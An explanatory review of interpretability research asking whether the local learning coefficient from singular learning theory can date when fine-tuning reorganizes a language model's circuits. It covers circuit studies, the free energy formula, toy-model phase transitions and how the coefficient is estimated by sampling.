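# Can the local learning coefficient date when fine-tuning reorganizes a language model?

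## What does it mean to date a reorganization inside a fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network. Developers use it to turn a general language model, which continues any text, into an assistant, a translator or a programming tool. They can measure its effect on the model's answers fairly easily, but it is much harder to find out what happens inside the model and when. The existing mechanisms might keep working as before, handle new inputs, or be replaced. One proposed tool for dating such changes is the local learning coefficient (LLC), a quantity from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. It measures how tightly the training data constrain a network's weights. Researchers have tried it mostly on small networks that they trained from scratch. Whether it can date changes during fine-tuning depends on what changes occur and how researchers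 could check the dates.

### Training and fine-tuning

A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. At each training step, an optimizer computes, on a batch of text, the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the move. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Any attempt to date an internal change relies on a series of checkpoints, so their spacing limits how precise the date can be.

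Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a broad body of text, while fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on narrower data. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual recipe as a smaller dataset and a learning rate often one to three orders of magnitude below that of pretraining. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 addition has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$.

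### Circuits, and the induction circuit in particular

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers with two main kinds of component. At each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to the earlier positions and copies information from those with high weight. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at a single position. Both add their results to a running vector at each position, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A circuit is a set of these components and their connections that carries out an identifiable task. Researchers test whether a component belongs to a circuit by ablation, which means removing its output or replacing it with something uninformative, such as its average. The ablation effect is the resulting change in the model's predictions.

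The standard example is a pair of attention heads that together complete repeated patterns. Given "a b c a b", a good guess for the next token is "c", whatever the letters stand for. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trace how a transformer makes this prediction. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the position of "c" also carries the information "preceded by b". In a later layer, an induction head at the final "b" matches the current token against this information, attends to "c", and raises the probability of "c". The prediction needs both heads. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) identify induction heads by running the model on random tokens repeated once, where only the repetition can help predict the next token.

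Fittschen and colleagues also measured how much the circuit contributes. They trained a model of 127 million weights on English, wiped everything tied to its vocabulary, and trained it again on other English text. The pretrained body gave it a large advantage over a random one. Copying two previous-token heads, four induction heads and the first layer into an otherwise random network preserved 79% of that advantage after 30 million words. Re-randomizing the same parts of the pretrained network left only 6%. Copying the six heads without the first layer preserved only 15%. The heads depend on a constant signal from that layer's MLP, so a circuit can stop working even when its best-known heads are unchanged.

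Researchers can also roughly date when the induction circuit forms in a model trained from scratch. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that in every model with more than one layer, induction heads form within a short window early on. During this window, the loss curve has a bump and the models get sharply better at using earlier context. Fine-tuning takes smaller steps and starts with circuits already in place, so it may not produce such an abrupt change.

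### Strengthening, redirecting, replacing

Fine-tuning can strengthen a mechanism, so that the same components do the same job more effectively. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which the text places objects in seven boxes and the model completes a sentence like "Box F contains the". They isolated a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Two versions of the model further trained on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one without, got 82% of the answers right, compared with 66% for the original. With all other heads ablated, the same 72 heads still reached 73% and 72% in these versions, and they still worked by passing along the position of the right box. This isn't purely a case of strengthening, though, because a new search in the arithmetic models found a circuit of 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus a hundred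 others.

Redirecting a mechanism applies it to new inputs while leaving it largely unchanged. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) asked why models drop a correct answer when the prompt adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B". Most pretrained models already do this in plain text, largely through a handful of attention heads. They rarely do it in chat format, because they rarely answer correctly there without the hint. After LoRA fine-tuning on about 200 generic assistant examples, none with such hints, Llama-3.1-8B did it in chat format too. Resetting eight heads to their hint-free output then reversed 54% to 73% of the switched answers, while resetting random heads reversed at most 3%. Copying the pretrained model's query and output weights for such heads into a finished assistant barely changed its behaviour, so the relevant difference lay elsewhere in the network.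 A measurement confined to those weights could easily miss the redirection.

In a second case, described in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction in the residual stream of pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it to the activations of a reasoning model built on Llama made that model stop and reconsider ("Wait") more often, but adding it to the pretrained model had no such effect. They examined only one reasoning model, and the direction explains only part of the behaviour.

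Replacement, where other components take over the computation, is harder to establish. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, extracted circuits throughout the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B and report that critical attention components migrate, while MLP components mostly stay put. But their distance measure sums the absolute change in every connection's causal effect, so a circuit that only grew stronger could score as one that moved. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, counted which parts entered and left the circuit between LoRA checkpoints, on mathematical tasks that the pretrained model did badly. Connections turned over two to three times as fast as components. This count includes only the top 5% of connections by estimated importance, and uneven strengthening can push a connection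 across that cutoff. Still, the contrast with Prakash and colleagues makes sense if a model mostly keeps its circuit for a task it can already do and has to rewire only for tasks it can't.

A model reorganizes when different components take over a computation, or when the same components start computing something different. Replacement counts as reorganization and strengthening does not, while redirecting counts only on some inputs. On plain text, the hint-following heads did what they had done before, but on chat prompts they carried answers they had not carried previously. A claim that a model reorganized therefore has to name the data on which it did so.

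### Why behaviour and loss do not settle it

Networks with the same loss can compute their outputs in essentially different ways, as Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat*. For example, Jain and colleagues built a small transformer to count one letter in a string, then fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by a fixed number $q$. A network can get every such example right by counting the old letter and adding $q$. It then appears to have replaced one skill with another, but it still has the old skill under a thin "wrapper". Jain and colleagues often found such wrappers in their synthetic tasks, and a few gradient steps on the old data were enough to restore the original behaviour.

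Behaviour can also be a poor guide to when a model changes internally. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but they continued to represent a deleted rule and its surviving synonyms as equivalent until orders of magnitude more steps had passed. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the time until the behaviour changes and quadruples the time until the representations do. Behaviour and representations had developed together during pretraining on the same grammar, so the timing of one indicated the timing of the other, but this did not hold during fine-tuning. A change in representations does not prove that circuits have changed, but it is an internal event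 that a detector should register.

The ordinary loss curve fell smoothly toward its optimum and didn't reveal the late change. The change did show up in the loss on test sequences with deleted rules in the context and permitted rules in the continuation, but constructing that test required full knowledge of the grammar.

Circuits can also change substantially when accuracy changes little. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on sets of questions it already answered perfectly. Its accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, yet by their measure the attention part of the circuits changed about 60% as much as it did on tasks the model had done poorly before fine-tuning.

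### The detection problem

Suppose a fine-tuning run saves checkpoints at steps $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_N$. A detector combines a signal $s(t)$, which is a number computed at each checkpoint, with a rule that picks change points $\hat\tau$ from the resulting curve, such as the steps where the curve leaves a plateau.

Checking the detector takes an independent causal measurement of the mechanism. One could ablate every head at every checkpoint and list the effects on a fixed set of prompts. If all the effects grow in proportion, the mechanism has strengthened. If they shrink for some heads and grow for others, the computation has probably moved. If they stay put on plain text and rise from near zero on chat prompts, fine-tuning has redirected the mechanism. (Heads can also keep their effects and compute something different, which takes finer experiments to see.) Call the step of the reorganization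 $\tau$, and allow a tolerance of $\delta$ steps. Then:

- A *false alarm* is a change point in the signal with no reorganization within $\delta$ steps of it.
- A *miss* is a reorganization with no change point within $\delta$ steps.
- When the two do match, the signal has a *lead* of $\tau - \hat\tau$ steps if its change point comes first, and a *lag* of $\hat\tau - \tau$ steps if it comes second.

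Suppose ablation dates the reorganization to step 600 and the signal jumps at step 450. The jump counts as a lead of 150 steps if the tolerance is 200 steps, but as a false alarm, with the reorganization missed, if the tolerance is 100. Researchers therefore have to fix the tolerance and the rule before they look at the curves. They also have to count the change points, because ten spread evenly over a run of 2,000 steps, with a tolerance of 100, would match a reorganization at any step. Under these definitions, a jump that comes from strengthening alone is a false alarm, even though it reflects a real change in the model.

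*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of 124 million to 7 billion weights before and after full fine-tuning. The layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the layers that mattered most for the task. A signal that responds to the amount of internal change is therefore likely to give false alarms, because it will also respond to changes unrelated to the mechanism.

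The causal measurement also has limits. Ablation can hardly damage a skill that the model lacks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that during the pretraining of a model with about a billion weights, accuracy on several tasks stayed near chance for most of the run, which made the ablation effects nearly impossible to interpret. The same problem will arise early in fine-tuning on a task that the model cannot yet do. Redundancy is another problem, because when either of two heads can do a job, removing one changes little. So $\tau$ is an estimate with an error, and a lead or lag smaller than that error is not meaningful.

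### Developmental interpretability

In July 2023, researchers from singular learning theory and AI alignment published an outline of developmental interpretability, a research programme for finding such moments. They proposed to study structure as it forms during training, whereas most work on the insides of networks examines a finished model. Their working hypothesis was that enough structure forms in sudden transitions for these to organize the study of the rest. They acknowledged that the transitions in the theory, which concern a probability distribution over weights as data accumulate, differ from abrupt changes in a single training run. The research organisation Timaeus pursues the programme with mathematicians and computer scientists at several universities, including Melbourne, Oxford and Amsterdam. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in an online review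 of AI safety research, puts the wider field at the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time staff.

Abrupt changes in a model are a safety concern because they give developers no trend to extrapolate, as slow changes do. Olsson and colleagues point out that abilities such as multi-digit addition have appeared abruptly, and that undesired behaviour could do the same. Fine-tuning matters here because, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note, it is one of the main ways developers try to make models behave as intended.

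The tests described so far mostly began with a known mechanism or a task chosen to expose one. A developer fine-tuning a new assistant doesn't know in advance which mechanisms to look for, least of all a harmful one that nobody expected. Even a familiar mechanism may form in different places in different runs. When Fittschen and colleagues ran three trainings from the same random network body, with different data order and vocabulary, the runs had no induction heads in common. When the starting body already contained the circuit, the induction heads ended up in nearly the same places each time. So a developer may know where to look for circuits the model already had, but not for those that form during fine-tuning.

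A detector that needed only the weights, the loss and a dataset would get around this, and the LLC needs only those inputs. The detector would be useful even without explaining what had changed, as long as it picked out the few checkpoints worth the slow work of circuit analysis from the 200 or so that a closely monitored run can produce.

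## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and why might it change with a mechanism?

Moving a trained network's weights in some directions ruins its predictions, while moving them in others has no effect. The local learning coefficient (LLC) roughly counts the directions that the data constrain, and weakly constrained directions count for less. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it from a quantity that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe defined for a whole model. Their version describes the neighbourhood of a single setting of the weights, so it can differ from one checkpoint to the next.

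### Counting directions by volume

Let $L(w)$ be the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution rather than over a finite sample. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of it, and draw a small ball $B$ around $w^*$. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, the nearby weight settings that are almost as good as $w^*$ fill the volume

$$V(\epsilon) = \mathrm{Vol}\{\,w \in B : L(w) - L(w^*) \le \epsilon\,\}.$$

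This volume shrinks as the tolerance does. The LLC, written $\lambda$, is the exponent that governs how fast:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1} \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0.$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. When $m = 1$, the logarithm drops out, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. Lau and colleagues describe the LLC in this case as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

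Simple losses show how the counting works:

- For $L = w^2$, the settings within tolerance run from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Their length is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2.
- For $L = w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. The data still constrain this weight, but more loosely.
- If the loss doesn't depend on $w$ at all, the length never shrinks. An unused direction contributes 0.
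- For $L = (u+v)^2$, the settings within tolerance form a strip along the line $u + v = 0$, with a width proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The LLC is 1/2 although there are two weights, because only their sum matters.
- For $L = a_1w_1^2 + \dots + a_dw_d^2$ with every $a_i$ positive, the region is an ellipsoid with half-axes $\sqrt{\epsilon/a_i}$. Its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so $d$ fully constrained weights have an LLC of $d/2$, the largest value possible.

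The multiplicity matters when free directions cross. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example $L = u^2v^2$. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minima form two crossing lines. On the square from $-1$ to $1$, the area where the loss is at most $\epsilon$ is $4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac12\log(1/\epsilon))$, which gives an LLC of 1/2 and a multiplicity of 2. Away from the crossing, the loss constrains one direction and leaves the other free. The extra low-loss area around the crossing produces the logarithm.

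If the loss is a product of powers, $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$, each weight that appears in it gives a ratio $1/(2k_j)$. The LLC is the smallest ratio, and the multiplicity is the number of weights that tie for it. For example, $u^2v^4$ has an LLC of 1/4. By a theorem of algebraic geometry, suitable changes of coordinates bring any analytic loss into this form (with a correction for how the new coordinates stretch volume), but finding those coordinates is hard. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, notes that exact values are known only for special cases, and derives upper bounds for a wider class of networks, still far simpler than a transformer. For language models, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights near a checkpoint.

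### What curvature leaves out

A more familiar way to describe a minimum is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its trace adds up the curvature in all directions, and its rank counts the directions with any curvature. Both can mislead, as a few two-weight losses show:

| Loss near the minimum | Hessian trace | Hessian rank | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2 + v^2$ | 4 | 2 | 1 |
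| $100u^2 + 100v^2$ | 400 | 2 | 1 |
| $u^2$ ($v$ unused) | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $u^2 + v^4$ | 2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| $u^4 + v^4$ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $u^2v^4$ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The trace rises a hundredfold between the top two rows, even though the same two directions are constrained in both. The rank is more useful because the LLC is exactly half the rank in the simplest cases (*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). But the rank doesn't distinguish a quartic direction from a completely free one. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason to prefer the LLC.

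Curvature also depends on how the network is parameterized. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction the same. This rescaling changes the Hessian but not the LLC. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, reversible change of coordinates that preserves the loss also preserves the LLC. Such a change stretches small volumes by a bounded factor, which affects $c$ but not the exponent.

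This insensitivity to curvature is useful for dating a reorganization, because strengthening an existing mechanism does not count as one. If fine-tuning only made the loss more sensitive to the same directions, the exact LLC would not change. Practical estimates use a finite tolerance, so they are only partly insensitive to curvature.

### How a mechanism could affect the count

Suppose a component has ten internal weights and one output weight that multiplies its result. On data for which the component is useless, the best output weight is zero. The internal weights can then take any values, so the component typically adds only 1/2 to the LLC. On other data, a low loss might require one particular output, and any change to the eleven weights might raise the loss. The component then adds 11/2. Levine describes the same effect in matrices, where a column of zeros in one layer's weights discards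 one output of the previous layer, so the weights that produce that output are free to vary.

The LLC could rise when a component comes into use and fall when that component becomes redundant. It also depends on the data distribution as well as the network, so the same weights can have different LLCs on plain text and on chat prompts.

A high LLC does not mean that the task is complicated, though. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight, $f(x,w) = w^8f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 if the data come from $f_1$, but only 1/16 if they come from the lookup table, because the loss is then proportional to $w^{16}$. The example is artificial, but it shows that the LLC measures how tightly the data constrain a particular network's weights. Another network could have a different LLC for the same function.

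### The free energy formula

Singular learning theory gives a reason why learning might jump between regions with different LLCs. The argument concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior distribution $\varphi(w)$ over the weights and updates it on $n$ examples. If $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on those examples, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}$. The free energy of a region $U$ of weight space is

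$$F_n(U) = -\log \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

so regions with low free energy have high posterior probability. For a region around a local minimum $w^*$, and under some technical conditions, Watanabe's formula says that

$$F_n(U) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{bounded terms}.$$

A rough calculation shows where the terms come from. The factor $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ stays close to its maximum where the loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum and falls off quickly elsewhere. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$. Taking minus the logarithm of the first factor gives $nL_n(w^*)$, the total loss of the best solution in the region. The volume is about $c\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$, which gives the terms with $\lambda$ and $m$. As $n$ grows, this volume shrinks, and it shrinks faster when the LLC is higher. The bounded terms include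 the effects of the prior and the constant $c$.

Keeping only the largest terms, $F \approx nL + \lambda\log n$. The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the LLC term only logarithmically, so a simple but inaccurate solution can win on little data and lose on more. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B, but an LLC that is lower by 5. Then

$$F_A - F_B \approx 0.01\,n - 5\log n.$$

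At 1,000 examples this is about $-25$, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours A. At 10,000 it is about $+54$ and favours B. The two are equal when $n/\log n = 500$, near $n = 4{,}170$. The switch is fairly sharp, with the odds going from 100 to 1 for A at about 3,640 examples to 100 to 1 for B at about 4,690. Where it happens also depends on the terms left out. If they favoured A by 3, the switch would move to about 4,510.

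If the two solutions have the same loss, the gap is $(\lambda_A - \lambda_B)\log n$ (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026), so more data only strengthens the preference for the solution with the lower LLC. If the LLCs differ by 1 and there are 1,000 examples, that solution is favoured by a factor of about 1,000, other things being equal.

### Two kinds of transition in a toy network

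In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the formula on a network small enough to analyse exactly. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who fine-tuned Mistral-7B.) Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions to hold them. Their network takes in six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, compresses them to two, and tries to reconstruct all six. It computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx + b)$, where $W$ has twelve entries and $b$ has six. Each column of $W$ is an arrow in the plane that represents one input.

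Many of the important solutions are regular polygons. In the hexagon, the six arrows point to its corners, so every input has a direction of its own. The pentagon represents only five inputs. For three of these solutions, Chen and colleagues derived the exact LLC and loss:

| Solution | Treatment of the sixth input | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Always outputs 0 | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias | Always outputs a constant, 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
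| Hexagon | Encodes it | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

Each of these values is half the number of constrained directions. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the output, so 17 of the hexagon's 18 directions are constrained and its LLC is 17/2. In the plain pentagon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary, which frees three more directions and lowers the LLC to 14/2.

A Bayesian transition is a switch in the posterior as the number of examples grows. Using the free energy formula and an estimate of the prior's effect, Chen and colleagues predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 601 examples. They then sampled from the posterior using ten datasets at each of a range of sizes, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is good agreement for an asymptotic formula at such small $n$, but without the estimated effect of the prior, the loss and LLC terms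 would put the switch at about 445.

A dynamical transition happens during a single training run, when gradient descent moves away from one solution and settles near another. Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples, starting near four-sided solutions. In some runs, the loss plateaued at the values of known polygon solutions. Whenever the loss dropped to a new plateau, the estimated LLC rose sharply. One sequence went from a four-sided solution to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with a positive bias.

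None of the runs went from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the posterior favours the hexagon at 1,000 examples. The posterior depends on all regions of weight space at once, whereas gradient descent has to move through weight space from its current position. Chen and colleagues note that a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the regions are far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss.

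They also proposed a weaker link in the other direction, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis that every dynamical transition has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. Their analysis supported this for six of the eight transitions they observed in training and was inconclusive for the other two. The hypothesis is fairly easy to satisfy, though. If the constant terms are ignored, a transition that lowers the loss has a switching point when the LLC rises and none when it falls, so the hypothesis mostly amounts to the claim that the LLC rises whenever training reaches a lower loss. This does not always hold in larger networks. Hoogland and colleagues found stretches of transformer training in which the estimated LLC fell, and they call a full theoretical account of these an open problem. The formula does allow the LLC to fall at constant loss, since that also lowers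 the free energy.

### Does a change in the LLC mean that the mechanism changed?

Using the LLC as a detector means inferring a change in mechanism from a change in its value. The free energy formula supports this inference less than it may appear to. In the formula, $n$ is the number of examples the learner has taken into account, but in a fine-tuning run the dataset usually has a fixed size and the number of gradient steps increases instead. The theory gives no way to convert a switch at 4,170 examples into a switch at a particular training step. Levine calls the theory exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for stochastic gradient descent, although he points to work that derives gradient descent and other optimizers as approximations to a Bayesian update rule.

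The formula is also asymptotic, so it omits some terms. In the toy network, Chen and colleagues could estimate one of them, the prior's contribution, and check the result by sampling. Nobody can do this for a language model, where the omitted terms could shift or remove a predicted switch. Lau and colleagues add that it is unclear whether one of the theory's technical conditions holds for real data.

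The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and most checkpoints are not local minima. Levine explains that in simple models that learn in steps, the plateaus sit near saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Some nearby weights then have a lower loss than the checkpoint, so the volume within tolerance does not shrink to zero as the tolerance does, and the definition does not apply where researchers would like to mark the end of a stage. Sampling-based estimates are often still sensible there. Hoogland and colleagues got stable values throughout training by keeping the sampler close to the checkpoint. They speculate that the estimate may be the LLC of a different loss surface, on which the checkpoint is a critical point.

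If two minima have different exact LLCs, no smooth, reversible change of coordinates can turn the loss surface around one into the surface around the other. The data therefore constrain the weights differently at the two minima, however training got from one to the other. This holds whether or not gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning. The resemblance matters for the further claims that such changes should be sudden and that plateaus in the curve should separate meaningful stages. Even a real change in how the data constrain the weights need not be a change in mechanism, because some weights might become redundant while the same heads perform the same computation.

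Conversely, an unchanged LLC does not imply an unchanged mechanism, even when the LLC is known exactly. The hexagon and the pentagon with a positive bias both have an LLC of 8.5, but the hexagon encodes the sixth input, while the pentagon always outputs the same value for it. Those two solutions can be distinguished by their loss, but two pentagons that leave out different inputs, such as the sixth and the first, have the same loss and the same LLC by symmetry.

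Transformers have this symmetry too. Exchanging all the weights of two attention heads in the same layer changes neither the network's output nor its LLC. If a computation moved from one head to the other and the two ended up with each other's old weights, the model would have reorganized, but its LLC would be the same before and after. The LLC might change during the exchange, but this would be visible only in a checkpoint saved at the right moment. An exact exchange is unlikely in practice. However, an approximate exchange would also be hard to detect, as would the replacement of one mechanism by an unrelated one that happened to have a similar LLC. Computing the LLC separately for each head could make these changes easier to detect, because it would show where the constrained weights are.

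Researchers who use the LLC generally accept that theory doesn't settle whether these transitions are relevant to real deep learning. Filan put the question to Murfet, a co-author of both the toy-network study and the paper that introduced the LLC, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Murfet answered that the step from Bayesian learning to training by gradient descent has no rigorous justification at present. Experiments have to show whether the transitions suggested by the theory occur. Murfet also said that the absolute LLC values estimated for language models are probably wrong, and put more trust in how the estimates change during training.

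This is a reasonable defence of a research hypothesis, but the hypothesis still has to be tested by comparing the LLC curve with independent evidence about the network. In the toy network, this comparison was possible because the solutions were already known, and the two agreed. Hoogland and colleagues made a similar comparison for small transformers, also trained from scratch, and found that most of the stages coincided with changes in structure or behaviour. They call this preliminary evidence and say future work should try to establish whether the link is causal.

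## How is the coefficient estimated, and what distorts the estimate?

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling, because nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions. They draw random weight settings near a checkpoint, favoring those with low loss, and average how much the loss at these settings exceeds the loss at the checkpoint. This average is larger when the data constrain more directions in weight space.

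### The estimator

Let $w^*$ be the checkpoint and $L_n$ the average loss on $n$ examples. The draws come from the localized posterior, a probability distribution with density proportional to

$$\exp\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\}.$$

The first term favours a low loss. The second penalizes distance from the checkpoint and takes the place of the small ball in the definition of the LLC. The estimate is

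$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\bigr),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the draws.

A short calculation without the penalty shows why this recovers the volume exponent. Let $K(w)$ be the rise in loss above a minimum. If the volume where $K \le \epsilon$ shrinks like $\epsilon^\lambda$, then the integral of $e^{-n\beta K}$ shrinks like $(n\beta)^{-\lambda}$ as $n\beta$ grows. The average of $K$ is minus the derivative of this integral's logarithm with respect to $n\beta$, which is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

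The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how far the draws can move into regions of higher loss, with lower values letting them reach higher losses. Watanabe proved that if $\beta = 1/\log n$, the average of $nL_n$ matches the largest terms of the free energy as $n$ grows, so Lau and colleagues use that value. With a million examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,000. The theory assumes a neighbourhood with a hard edge, but the estimator uses a soft penalty. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the penalty leads to the same coefficient under conditions on $\gamma$ that they leave to future work.

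### Running the sampler

The usual way to get the draws is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which follows noisy gradients:

1. Start a chain at the checkpoint, $w = w^*$.
2. At each step, compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples, $\nabla L_m(w)$, and change the weights by
$$\Delta w = \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\bigl(-n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\bigr) + \text{noise},$$
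where the noise in each weight has variance $\epsilon$.
3. Discard the early steps, known as burn-in, during which the loss is still climbing from its starting value.
4. Average the batch losses over the remaining steps and over several chains, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply by $n\beta$.

Without the noise, each sampling step would be a step of gradient descent with a pull back toward the checkpoint. Computing the gradient also produces the batch loss, so a sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step.

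Four settings matter most. The sample size and the temperature affect the distribution only through their product $n\beta$, which determines how much the loss can rise among the draws, so many researchers set $n\beta$ directly. The localization strength $\gamma$ determines how far the chain can move in directions that barely change the loss. The step size $\epsilon$ (a different quantity from the loss tolerance $\epsilon$ in the previous section) must be large enough for the chain to explore the neighbourhood in the available steps, but small enough to keep the steps accurate.

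### Sharpening alone moves the estimate

A quadratic loss shows what the settings do. Let $L = \tfrac12(\mu_1w_1^2 + \dots + \mu_dw_d^2)$, with the checkpoint at the minimum and every curvature $\mu_i$ positive. The exact LLC is $d/2$. Under the localized posterior, each weight follows a bell curve with variance $1/(n\beta\mu_i + \gamma)$, so the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i + \gamma}.$$

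A direction counts for nearly 1/2 if its curvature is far above $\gamma/(n\beta)$, for nearly nothing if it is far below, and for 1/4 if it is exactly there. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold. With $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 1$, the threshold is about 0.033. Three directions then contribute as follows:

| Curvature | Contribution | Contribution after tripling the curvature |
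|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| Total | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The exact LLC is 1.5 in both columns. The estimate is well below that, and it rises by 12% when the same three directions become sharper. Fine-tuning that only strengthens an existing mechanism could raise the estimate in the same way and be mistaken for reorganization.

Weaker localization helps in this example. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the estimate is 1.37 before the tripling and 1.45 after. But lowering the threshold helps only if few directions have curvatures near the new threshold. If a network's curvatures were spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, with $N$ directions for every factor of ten, tripling them all would add about $0.24N$ to the estimate wherever the threshold was.

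Very strong localization removes the LLC's main advantage over curvature. When $\gamma$ is much larger than every $n\beta\mu_i$, the formula reduces to $n\beta/(2\gamma)$ times the sum of the curvatures $\mu_i$, which is the trace of the Hessian.

### Tests against known answers

The estimator has two sources of error that researchers can test separately. SGLD may sample the localized posterior incorrectly, and the posterior may yield a wrong estimate even with perfect sampling.

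Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which uses the whole dataset at every step and rejects some proposed moves to correct the error from finite step sizes. On a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units and between 100 and 100,000 examples, the two methods gave nearly identical estimates. SGLD was much faster, especially on the larger datasets. Batch noise therefore distorted the estimates little in this network. But both methods sampled near the same known solution, so their agreement is little evidence of SGLD's accuracy at checkpoints in the middle of training.

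Testing the whole procedure requires a network whose LLC is known. The largest such networks available are deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear step between them. They can compute only what a single matrix can, but they have many redundant weights. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for their learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues randomly generated several hundred of these networks, with about a thousand to 100 million weights, and found that the estimates closely followed the formula, even when the sampler started from a solution found by gradient descent.

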